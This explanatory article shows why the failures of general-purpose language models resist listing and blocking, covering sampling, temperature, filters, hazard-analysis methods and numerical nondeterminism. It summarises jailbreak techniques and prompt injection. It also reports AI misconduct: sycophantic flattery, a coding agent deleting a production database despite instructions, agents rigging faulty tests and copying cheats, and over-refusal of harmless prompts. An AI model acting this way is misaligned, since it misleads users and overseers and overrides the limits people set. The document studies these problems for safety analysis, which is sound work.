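# Why unwanted behaviours of general-purpose language models are hard to list and block: generality and non-determinism

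## How a language model system works and how its behaviour is restricted

A language model is a computer program that takes text and continues it. Developers do not train a general-purpose model for any single task. Users choose the tasks, so the same model may draft a complaint to a landlord, explain a blood test and repair a spreadsheet formula. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on general-purpose models.

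An unwanted behaviour is an output or action that the law prohibits, or that the developer or the operator (the business that builds a product on the model) wants to prevent, such as a recipe for a nerve agent, an invented court case in a legal brief or an email to the wrong customer. With ordinary software, engineers can often list the forbidden outcomes, test for each and block it. This is hard with general-purpose models because they accept any text, so nobody knows beforehand what people will ask of them. They are also non-deterministic, which means that the same request can lead to different outputs. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described how developers could forecast a model's average error across its training text quite well, but not its specific capabilities, inputs and outputs.

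People responsible for a language model system will want to know whether they can list its failures before release, whether anyone can guarantee that a given failure will never occur, and how much legitimate use a developer prevents by blocking failures. The answers depend on how the model generates text and on the components between the model and the user.

### Tokens, sampling and temperature

Models read and write text as tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. In English, a token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Capitals and spaces affect how text is divided, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can all become different tokens.

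At each step, the model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them, which is called sampling. The software adds the token to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. A 300-word answer takes roughly 400 draws.

Suppose someone sends a request that the model should refuse, and the answer can begin with one of only three words: "Sorry" (probability 0.90), "Unfortunately" (0.08) or "Sure" (0.02). The answer therefore starts as a refusal with probability 0.98. If a thousand people send this request, about twenty will see an answer that starts to comply, with "Sure".

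The opening of an output matters because every later token continues from it. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) observe that a few tokens are typically enough to tell whether a model is refusing, since refusals start with predictable phrases such as "I'm sorry". They link this to an earlier finding that safety training mostly shapes the first few tokens of an output.

Temperature is the setting that controls how random each draw is. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before it computes the probabilities. In the notation of Raschka, who has written an explainer on sampling, a token i with logit z_i gets the probability

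p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T), for T > 0.

A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution as it was. Lower values sharpen it and higher values flatten it, though the ranking of the tokens never changes. The same result comes from raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the total is one again. For the three-word example this gives:

| First word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
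|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.9917 | 0.90 | 0.691 |
| Unfortunately | 0.0078 | 0.08 | 0.206 |
| Sure | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.103 |

About one answer in 2,000 therefore begins by complying at the low setting, one in 50 at the middle setting and one in ten at the high setting, although the model is the same in each case.

Many systems also cut off unlikely tokens before the draw. Under top-p sampling, the software keeps the likeliest tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, then discards the rest. With a threshold of 0.95 and a temperature of 1, "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" together reach 0.98, so "Sure" drops out and this particular failure cannot happen. At a temperature of 2 the same two words reach only 0.897. "Sure" stays in the draw. (A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens and compliance can begin in many ways, so nobody should expect a cut-off to remove them all.)

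Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but does not eliminate it. The formula is undefined at zero because it would require dividing by zero, so much software instead takes the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. In the example, every answer would then open with "Sorry". Real systems still show some variation at zero, as Anthropic's *Glossary* notes. Some customers also cannot choose the setting. Anthropic rejects requests that set a non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5, and Pozo Ramos's *temperature* reports that other vendors have withdrawn the control too.

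Real models do vary in this way. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts twenty times each on each of four small open models, with temperatures from 0 to 1 and different random seeds (the numbers that start off the random draws). Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the twenty runs. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because they include changes from refusal to a partial answer and some changes caused by labelling errors. Answers varied most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for prompts about self-harm.

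Howard and colleagues tested seven open models at temperatures up to 2. On average, sampling preserved 91.9% of the models' refusals under greedy decoding. When they drew ten answers to each refused prompt, at least one was a coherent non-refusal for 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model. These rates will not apply directly to the leading commercial models, which are far larger than the models in both studies. A temperature of 2 is also double the value that Anthropic now fixes for its newer models.

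Reasoning models complicate the three-word example. They generate internal tokens, often a great many, before the visible answer starts. Each of these tokens is also drawn at random, so even the probabilities of "Sorry" and "Sure" can differ from one run to the next.

### What surrounds the model

People rarely use a language model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. A system is the model together with its instructions, tools, filters and serving software (the programs that pass requests to the model and return its answers).

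Suppose a customer types a question about a late delivery to a furniture shop's assistant. The serving software puts the shop's instructions in front of the question. These instructions, which developers call a system prompt, set rules for the whole conversation, and the customer normally does not see them. The software may also add earlier messages, a page from the returns policy and the output of a tool that looks up orders. All of this must fit in the context window, the amount of text the model can refer to while it generates an answer.

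The model receives the whole bundle as tokens, including extra tokens that mark where each message begins and who sent it. These markers help the model tell instructions from data, but they do not enforce the distinction. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that training cannot guarantee that a model will separate the two in every context. An attacker could therefore plant a sentence in a customer review that the model treats as a command, which security researchers call prompt injection.

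Safety classifiers are separate models, usually smaller, that check the main model's requests or outputs and can block them. Some check the request before the model generates anything. Others score the answer as the model produces it, token by token, and can stop it partway. Claude Opus 5.5 has classifiers for biology and for cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*. When one of them blocks a request, the customer's software receives a refusal that usually names the policy area. The software can then send the same request to another model, often a less capable one. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes this arrangement in detail.

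A block by a classifier is different from a refusal by the model, although Anthropic reports both under the same heading. In the three-word example, the classifier is another chance to catch the twenty answers in a thousand that open with "Sure". If it stopped 95% of them, one answer in a thousand overall would still get through.

An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by sending email or running code. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) describes a typical agent as a language model with a memory and tools to read and send email, browse the web and use stores of data. The model still only produces tokens, but some of them form commands that the surrounding software carries out. An unlucky draw of tokens would only produce a bad sentence in a chat window, but in an agent it can delete a file.

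### Four places to restrict behaviour

Developers and operators can restrict what a system does through training, instructions, filters and permissions.

After a language model learns to predict text, developers train it further on examples and on human rankings of its answers. For harmful requests, this further training shifts probability from words like "Sure" to words like "Sorry".

Instructions change the text that the model continues without changing the model itself. For example, a furniture shop's system prompt might include instructions to discuss only furniture and never to promise a refund.

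Filters inspect the model's inputs and outputs. They include safety classifiers and much simpler devices, such as lists of forbidden words.

Permissions determine which data and tools a model can use. If a shop does not connect its assistant to its payment system, the assistant cannot issue a refund, whatever text the model generates.

Baracaldo, who works at IBM Research, divides such measures into hard and soft enforcement. Hard enforcement is deterministic. A rule in ordinary code gives the same result every time, and engineers can often prove properties of it. Soft enforcement relies on a machine-learning model, so it succeeds only with some probability. Training, instructions and classifier-based filters are all soft. Baracaldo calls rules in a system prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement because the operator can only ask the model to follow them. Her main example is a coding agent that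 deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions to make no changes. She thinks access control on the database, a hard measure decades older than language models, would have prevented or at least limited the damage.

The *Survey* recommends deterministic controls wherever a rule can be expressed outside the model. If a document tells an agent to send a file to a web address, for instance, the application should refuse unless the user has separately authorised it. But much unwanted behaviour can't be captured by such a rule. Baracaldo's example is sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter and agree with their users. Researchers still dispute what counts as sycophancy, no deterministic mechanism prevents it, and she accepts that soft enforcement is the best available option.

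### Blocklists, allowlists and the two kinds of error

Ordinary software can specify what it permits with a blocklist or an allowlist. Consider a website that lets members upload photographs and needs to keep out malicious programs. A blocklist permits everything except what is on it, for example files ending in .exe or .bat. An attacker can then upload an .scr file, a screensaver format that Windows also runs as a program, and the site accepts it because nobody thought to list that format. An allowlist permits only what is on it, such as .jpg and .png files. This keeps out .scr files and dangerous formats that nobody has heard of yet, but it also rejects photographs from a member whose phone saves them as .heic.

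The screensaver that got past the blocklist is a false negative, and the rejected holiday picture is a false positive. For a language model's filter, a false negative is a harmful request it lets through, and a false positive is a harmless request it blocks. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that harmless cybersecurity work can trigger the cybersecurity classifier, which is a false positive.

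Software can easily check a file's ending but not the meaning of a text. It can enforce a list of forbidden words without error and still miss a threat that contains none of them. Baracaldo contrasts such a list with the rule "prevent hateful speech", which is much closer to what the operator wants but which only a trained classifier can attempt to apply. She thinks running both is sensible in some cases.

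People also look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists methods including writing the request in Morse code, translating it into a language that is rare in the training data, and splitting it into separate questions. In one illustration, instead of asking how to steal a car, the user asks how to reach the ignition switch in one conversation and which wires have to touch in another. Either question could come from someone repairing an old car. Many current models resist most of the methods in the report's list, but people keep finding new ones.

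An allowlist would block most of these tricks. It might be practical for the furniture shop, where someone could list the twenty things customers ask about deliveries and have the assistant decline everything else. For a general-purpose model, the list would have to cover every acceptable request, including those its makers have never thought of.

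## Why the failures of a general-purpose model cannot be listed in advance

### How engineers list failures

In 1949 the US military published a procedure for listing the ways equipment can fail. Engineers now call it failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and also use it outside the military, including in car factories and hospitals. Analysts first write down what each part of a design has to do. They then list the ways each part could stop doing it, called failure modes, and trace the effect of each failure mode up through the system.

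In an aircraft's brakes, for example, a rubber ring may keep two hydraulic channels apart. If it wears out, fluid leaks from one channel into the other. The pressure in the main brake hose drops, the left wheel does not brake, and the aircraft drifts sideways on the runway. Analysts score the failure's severity, its probability and how likely it is to go unnoticed, then multiply the scores to decide which problems to fix first. For this failure, they might require a second, independent hydraulic channel.

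A leak counts as a failure only because someone wrote down that the ring must keep the channels apart. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows an international engineering standard in defining a failure as the loss of a system's ability to perform a required function, or to perform it within specified limits.

The method can work for a language model that has one job. Suppose a coastguard uses a model only to translate English gale warnings into French. An analyst can work out the deviations: the translation might leave out a warning, change a wind speed or name the wrong stretch of sea. Any of these could send a fishing boat out into a storm. The coastguard can then add a small program to check that the same numbers appear in both versions.

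With a general-purpose model, the analyst cannot complete the first step, because nobody has written down the model's function. "Give a good answer to whatever the user asks" is too vague to serve as one, since the same output, such as an invented court case, can be a failure in a legal brief but appropriate in a crime novel. Without a stated function, the analyst cannot identify deviations from it, trace their effects or score them.

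Makers of driverless cars faced a milder form of this problem, since a car may encounter almost anything on a road. They responded by defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which they designed the car to behave properly. A driverless taxi's domain might include mapped city streets and exclude snow. Engineers can then look for hazards on those streets and have the car stop when it snows.

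Developers of general-purpose models had stated no such domain, and Khlaaf concluded that the number of applications made the models' risks intractable to evaluate. She proposes that developers and auditors choose an application, define its domain and assess the system within it. This would suit the furniture shop's assistant quite well. A company that sells an assistant for everything would need a domain that covers most of what people write about, and the risks within it would still be intractable to evaluate.

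### More inputs than anyone can test

Testers might hope to skip the function and simply try every input. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a prompt is 20 tokens long, about fifteen words of English. Each position can hold any of the 100,000 tokens, so the number of possible prompts is

100,000^20 = (10^5)^20 = 10^100.

A computer that had tested a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10^26. Nearly all of the 10^100 possible prompts are gibberish, but if only one in 10^60 made sense, 10^40 sensible prompts would remain. Many real requests are also much longer than fifteen words.

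Testing can work even when a program has too many possible inputs to try them all. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs, but engineers know the right answer for every pair and can prove that the program gives it. If it adds 1,204 and 377 correctly, they also have good reason to expect it to add 1,205 and 377 correctly.

Nobody can state the right answer to every request a language model might receive, and success on one prompt is weak evidence of success on similar prompts. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, report that changing the capital letters, spacing or characters between parts of a prompt can significantly shift a model's performance, even in larger models. They also describe many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of the forbidden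 behaviour. A handful of examples may do nothing while a much larger number works, so testing a short version of the prompt reveals little about how the model will respond to a long one.

Testers can still sample requests and estimate how often a known kind of failure occurs, but this does not give them a list of the failures they did not think to look for.

### What testers do not know before release

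Even a tester who could read every possible answer would not always know which ones were harmful. For example, someone might ask what time a particular primary school lets the children out. The answer is on the school's website and helps a grandparent who is collecting a child for the first time, but it is dangerous if the person asking is a father whom a court has ordered to stay away. Both people may type the same words and get the same reply, so a tester could not tell from the text which reply was harmful. Much technical knowledge raises the same difficulty because both attackers and defenders can use it.

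The tester also does not know everything the model can do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* argues that developers have a reason to build a larger model and release it quickly, because they can forecast that it will be better overall. However, they cannot forecast its particular abilities before they build it. The paper dates from 2022 and discusses models such as GPT-3, but Gipiškis and colleagues wrote two years later that some of a model's risks, uses and capabilities may be unknown even when it goes into service.

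Users can give a model new abilities after its release. If a prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, a model can often learn the task from them without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. According to Gipiškis and colleagues, people have used it to restore a model's ability to do tasks that developers had trained it not to do. A list of the model's abilities at release would therefore be incomplete for a user with the right examples.

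One suggestion is to borrow the safety factor from structural engineering. Builders may make the fasteners on a critical structure four or more times as strong as the expected load requires, which allows for much uncertainty about the load. Similarly, a model's developer would show that the current version is still some distance from a plausible dangerous one. But while an engineer can measure the load on a bolt, model developers have to rely on scores on related tasks, so they must first choose which dangerous ability to test for.

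People also invent new uses for a model. Developers can study how customers use the present model, but habits change, and may change fast, as OpenAI discovered in the spring of 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April to limit the damage and began withdrawing the update the next day.

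OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail the tests that the update had passed. OpenAI ran the updated model on sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. It also ran safety tests, which mostly looked for harm by malicious users but also covered subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff talked to the model, a practice they call "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people react to the old and new versions.

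The model's results on the question sets generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some staff said it felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the test results over the staff's impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI had already listed sycophancy as an unwanted behaviour. Its Model Spec, the published statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. The company had also discussed the risk internally for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI had no rule that a bad result would stop the release.

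The A/B test was arguably worse than no test, because it measured whether people liked the answers. People tend to like answers that flatter them, so a sycophantic model would score well because of the behaviour OpenAI wanted to avoid.

The update also combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately and found beneficial, so an analyst reviewing them one at a time would have approved each. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

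OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons was that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much of even a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Undeserved praise does little harm to someone who has written a limerick, but it can do a lot to someone who has decided to stop taking a prescribed medicine. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledged that one default personality could not suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

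OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy, so this failure was not strictly unforeseeable. But the company announced such tests only after the failure, and it expects the same to happen with other subtle problems. It writes that its evaluations will sometimes lag behind what it learns from real use.

### Failures that appear only in combination

FMEA normally considers one failure at a time and assumes that everything else is working. Two studies from November 2026 suggest that this assumption suits groups of agents poorly, because the result may be bad even when every agent does its assigned work.

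*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that ran on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a classifier that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They received 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the classifier on 100 others, 28 of which were sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one $500. The agents were instructed to build a classifier that catches at least 95% of the sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

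No classifier can meet both requirements, because catching 95% of the 28 cases means treating at least 27 people, and even with the other 73 discharged, the average cost is already $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how many lives to trade for how much money. The researchers measured safety as the share of sepsis patients who were treated, and ran each arrangement about thirty times per model.

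A team consisted of a project manager, which divided the work into eight parts, and eight coders, which could not message one another. The second task had the same structure. The agents built a program to recommend news articles, and the articles that attracted the most readers were mostly misinformation. This table shows how many percentage points the teams' average safety score fell below that of a single agent:

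| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task. An operator who had tested it alone, or even in a team on the news task, would have had no warning of the sepsis result.

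Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts to find out why. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished classifier on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they noticed it. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In a statistical analysis, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap, though they explained the news results much less well. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole and have the manager write a safety specification first.

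The coders' behaviour is hard to list as a fault because each stayed within its assigned part, as an agent normally should. An agent that rewrites other people's files on its own initiative is also a hazard.

To study cheating, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave each agent a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to get round a test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that test's input.

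Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, and 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The cause was one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be marked as accepted. When this sentence was given to agents working alone, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record but not the sentence. The sentence accurately describes how the software works, and a reviewer looking for dangerous instructions would not have flagged it.

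Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. When Vaid used another agent as a reviewer, the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat.

In the largest experiment, each of 256 agents could see the code of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one that always cheated. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents posted no warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

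These experiments are limited because most used a single model, Vaid planted the first cheat in most cases, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat. This is good evidence that developers can prevent the behaviour in at least this setting. However, Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up. A buyer therefore could not safely assume that any one supplier's models do not copy cheats.

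### Enumerating badness

Security engineers learned to distrust lists of bad things long before language models existed. In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, Marcus Ranum (2005), who built some of the early firewalls, described how administrators could once consider and block each of the fifteen or so well-known ways to break into a network. They kept using this approach after the number grew enormously, a practice he called "Enumerating Badness".

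Ranum's argument was mostly arithmetic. A typical antivirus program could detect more than 75,000 viruses, and by some estimates between 200 and 700 new threats appeared every month. He had about thirty legitimate programs on his own computer, so he argued that it made far more sense to list those and let nothing else run. He had taken a similar approach with a bank's website, which accepted only requests that matched a complete list of correctly formed addresses and sent all other traffic to a harmless server.

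When Ranum proposed this to executives, they would reply that their networks were too complicated for anyone to know every program in use. He had no patience with them, because he thought a chief technology officer should know what the company's technology was doing.

With a general-purpose model the executives have a point, since the allowlist would be as endless as the blocklist.

Another of Ranum's methods requires less knowledge in advance. In 1994 he wrote software that discarded every firewall log entry of a kind he knew to be uninteresting and showed him the rest. It turned up errors he would never have thought to look for. Companies that run language models can similarly search their records for oddities, but they find the failures after release, and someone still has to judge whether an odd conversation is bad.

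In 2021 Raji, Bender and colleagues made a related criticism of benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions on which developers compare models, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum's last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. The paper argues that each benchmark is a finite collection assembled for a particular purpose, yet researchers had come to treat high scores on a few of them as a measure of general ability.

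### Listing categories instead of cases

A defender of lists can reply that a list doesn't need to include every case. Fire regulations save many lives by dealing with heat, fuel and exits, without describing every possible fire. Similarly, a few dozen categories of failure, such as invented facts, help with weapons and flattery, might cover nearly everything that matters. This is a good reply, and people have put real work into this approach.

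Gipiškis and colleagues compiled their catalogue at the AI Standards Lab to help writers of safety standards and codes of practice, especially under the European Union's AI Act. It describes sources of risk and ways to manage them in areas including training data collection, attacks, agents, cybersecurity and effects on society. They put it in the public domain so that anyone can copy entries into a standard. They recommend using it as a checklist to make safety teams much less likely to overlook something. They also state that the catalogue is not exhaustive, and that nobody should assume a list derived from it is.

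The catalogue appeared in October 2024, six months before the GPT-4o update. It lists sycophancy as a relatively benign example of specification gaming, in which a system achieves its assigned goal in a way that nobody wanted. A safety team at OpenAI reading the catalogue would have found the term, which OpenAI already knew.

Even with the category named, the team would still have had to decide where encouragement ends and sycophancy begins. It would also have had to choose which conversations to test, perhaps including some with people in distress, and what score would be bad enough to delay a release that users seemed to like. Gipiškis and colleagues deliberately leave such decisions open. Their entries explain what a measure is but not when to use it. They consider deciding whether a risk is acceptable to be arguably the hardest step, because it is partly a moral judgement.

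Khlaaf had made a similar objection to earlier collections of this kind. She wrote that a list of possible harms does not capture how they apply to a particular system, how likely they are or how to find them.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is meant to supply the missing procedure. The engineer Nancy Leveson proposed the theory behind it in the early 2000s and later developed the method with John Thomas. Engineers now use it in aviation, rail and other dangerous industries. STPA is based on the idea that accidents often come from bad interactions between parts that each work as designed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method's four stages.

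The analysts first list the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, showing the commands each person or program can give and the feedback they receive. Next, they check whether each command could be unsafe in any of four ways. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe command.

Suppose the furniture shop lets its assistant issue refunds and switch discounts on and off. The assistant could fail to issue a refund that the law requires. It could refund someone who has returned nothing. It could issue a refund too early, before the warehouse has checked the sofa. Or it could leave a discount on too long, so that a weekend offer runs for a month. The analysts can check every command on the diagram for these kinds of failure without knowing what a customer might type.

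Mylius applied STPA to an agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak confidential code. One unsafe action was a delay in shutting the agent down. A possible cause, which no test of the model would reveal, was that the security staff lacked the authority to overrule research managers who wanted the work finished. He reports that AI companies' safety frameworks mention expert workshops and internal discussions but describe no systematic way to identify hazards. STPA need not take much work. At Google, two engineers working part-time for five months applied it to the reliability of a service and found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

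The method works best where there are distinct commands to examine. An assistant that issues refunds has a few, but one that only talks has a single command, sending an answer. The analysts' second question then produces the entry "sends a harmful answer", which is true but leaves them still having to work out which answers would be harmful. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which also adapts STPA to AI, acknowledges that an AI system's capabilities can be probabilistic and distributed, which makes its hazards harder to identify and predict. The first stage also depends on people naming the losses, so the analysis will leave out any loss that nobody has thought of.

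Even so, STPA might well have helped with GPT-4o. A diagram of the training process would have shown that users' thumbs-up ratings fed into the model's rewards, and an analyst would have had to ask when that signal could do harm. In Vaid's experiments, a diagram would also have shown an automatic check that marked cheats as accepted. But no diagram would have revealed that one accurate sentence about this check could lead 30 of 68 agents to cheat, so Vaid had to run the agents and count how many did.

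## Where the randomness comes from and how it changes answers

In Vaid's experiment, 30 of the 68 agents cheated, although all 68 ran on the same model and had the same instructions. Some variation of this kind is deliberate, because the software draws each token at random. Answers also vary because of rounding errors, differences between chips, changes to web pages and unannounced updates. An operator can remove some of these causes, although doing so slows the model down, and has no control over others.

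### Deliberate sampling

In principle, the random draws are easy to repeat. A computer makes them with a pseudo-random number generator, a procedure that turns a starting number, called a seed, into a series of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same series. If nothing else changed, an operator who fixed the seed would get the same answer every time, even at a temperature of 1. OpenAI has offered customers a seed setting but promised only "mostly consistent" results, as Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic CHAOS*.

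Sampling is useful when people want variety, such as ten different names for a boat. Models also often do better at mathematics when they sample several solutions and the software picks the most common answer.

Sampling can also decide whether a user gets an answer at all. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts to each of six current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the providers' default settings. When a model refused a prompt that was not clearly harmful, Jordan sent it to that model four more times. For 399 of about 4,500 refusals, the model refused at least once and answered at least once in the new attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol had 9 such prompts and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 144. These prompts were harmless or merely controversial, so chance would decide whether most users who sent them got legitimate help.

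### Arithmetic that depends on other people's requests

At a temperature of zero the software takes the likeliest token and draws nothing, yet answers still vary. The explanation starts with rounding.

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three. It can hold 1,230 and 23.4 exactly, but their sum is 1,253.4, so it stores 1,250. Because of this rounding, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits,

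(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. It calculates (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 as 0, because the exact sum in the brackets needs 22 digits, more than it can store, so it drops the 0.1. It calculates 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) as 0.1, because the two large numbers cancel first. Both examples are from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The article also reports an experiment in which shuffling a list of eight numbers 10,000 times, and adding them up each time, gave 102 different totals.

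A language model computes its logits through very long sums, so a different order of addition shifts them slightly. This usually doesn't change the output, but if the two most likely tokens are almost tied, the shift can swap their order, and the software then continues with a different word.

Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models, and got exactly the same result every time. Many engineers had blamed the randomness on GPUs doing thousands of calculations at once and finishing them in a different order each time. The test rules out that explanation for the operations that matter here.

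The article's own explanation is batching. A server processes many users' requests together to save time. When the batch is large, each GPU core can compute a whole sum. When it is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and adds up the partial results. Splitting a sum changes how it is rounded, so the same question may get a different answer at three in the morning, when fewer people are using the server, than at noon.

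No text from other users' requests leaks into the answer. The server is technically deterministic, since an identical set of requests would produce identical outputs, but each user controls only one of those requests.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

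The company fixed this by rewriting the basic operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. With the new operations, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, the time a server took to produce 1,000 short answers rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some improvement.

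Both answers about Feynman's birthplace are correct, and most changes caused by batching are probably as harmless. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two open models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, again at a temperature of zero. For Qwen3-30B, the load changed the wording of 790 solutions but the final answer to only 33 problems. The model's score stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, because about as many answers became right as became wrong. An operator who looked only at the score would not notice that individual users could get different answers.

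Refusals can change in the same way. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 12% to 58% of responses were identical between runs at a temperature of zero. The verdict on whether the model had refused changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, and these changes nearly cancelled out too.

### Chips, number precision and long reasoning

Batch invariance keeps the order of addition fixed on one set-up, but results can still differ between two kinds of GPU, or between two GPUs and four. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much these differences matter. The NeurIPS conference listed the paper as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

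They ran four open models in twelve set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They also varied the number format. Many systems use a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps two or three decimal digits and so stores 1.00012 as 1. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven digits.

At a temperature of zero, more than 90% of one reasoning model's answers to a set of mathematics problems differed somewhere between set-ups with BF16, but only 2.2% did with FP32. In one BF16 example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% as the next word and "have" 43.91% on one set-up. On another, "have" was slightly more likely than "know", at 46.65% to 46.64%, and the answers diverged from there.

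FP32 makes the rounding errors so small that they rarely change which token the model outputs, although the order of addition can still vary. It also doubles memory use and running time, so Yuan and colleagues built a compromise that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. This needs about a third less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

Accuracy varied most for reasoning models. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the least stable reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve set-ups. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so that is a typical swing of only about three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. For the two models that do not reason at length, the standard deviation on AIME 2024 was under two points.

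Length is one reason for the difference. Suppose rounding changes one token in 10,000. A 300-token answer then has about a 3% chance of containing a change, while a 30,000-token chain of reasoning has a 95% chance. Yuan and colleagues also found that the two most likely tokens are often nearly tied in reasoning models. After a change, the model continues from different text, so it may try another method, make a different mistake or reason for much longer. The least stable model's answers to the competition problems typically varied in length by about 9,000 tokens between set-ups.

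### Repeatable serving today

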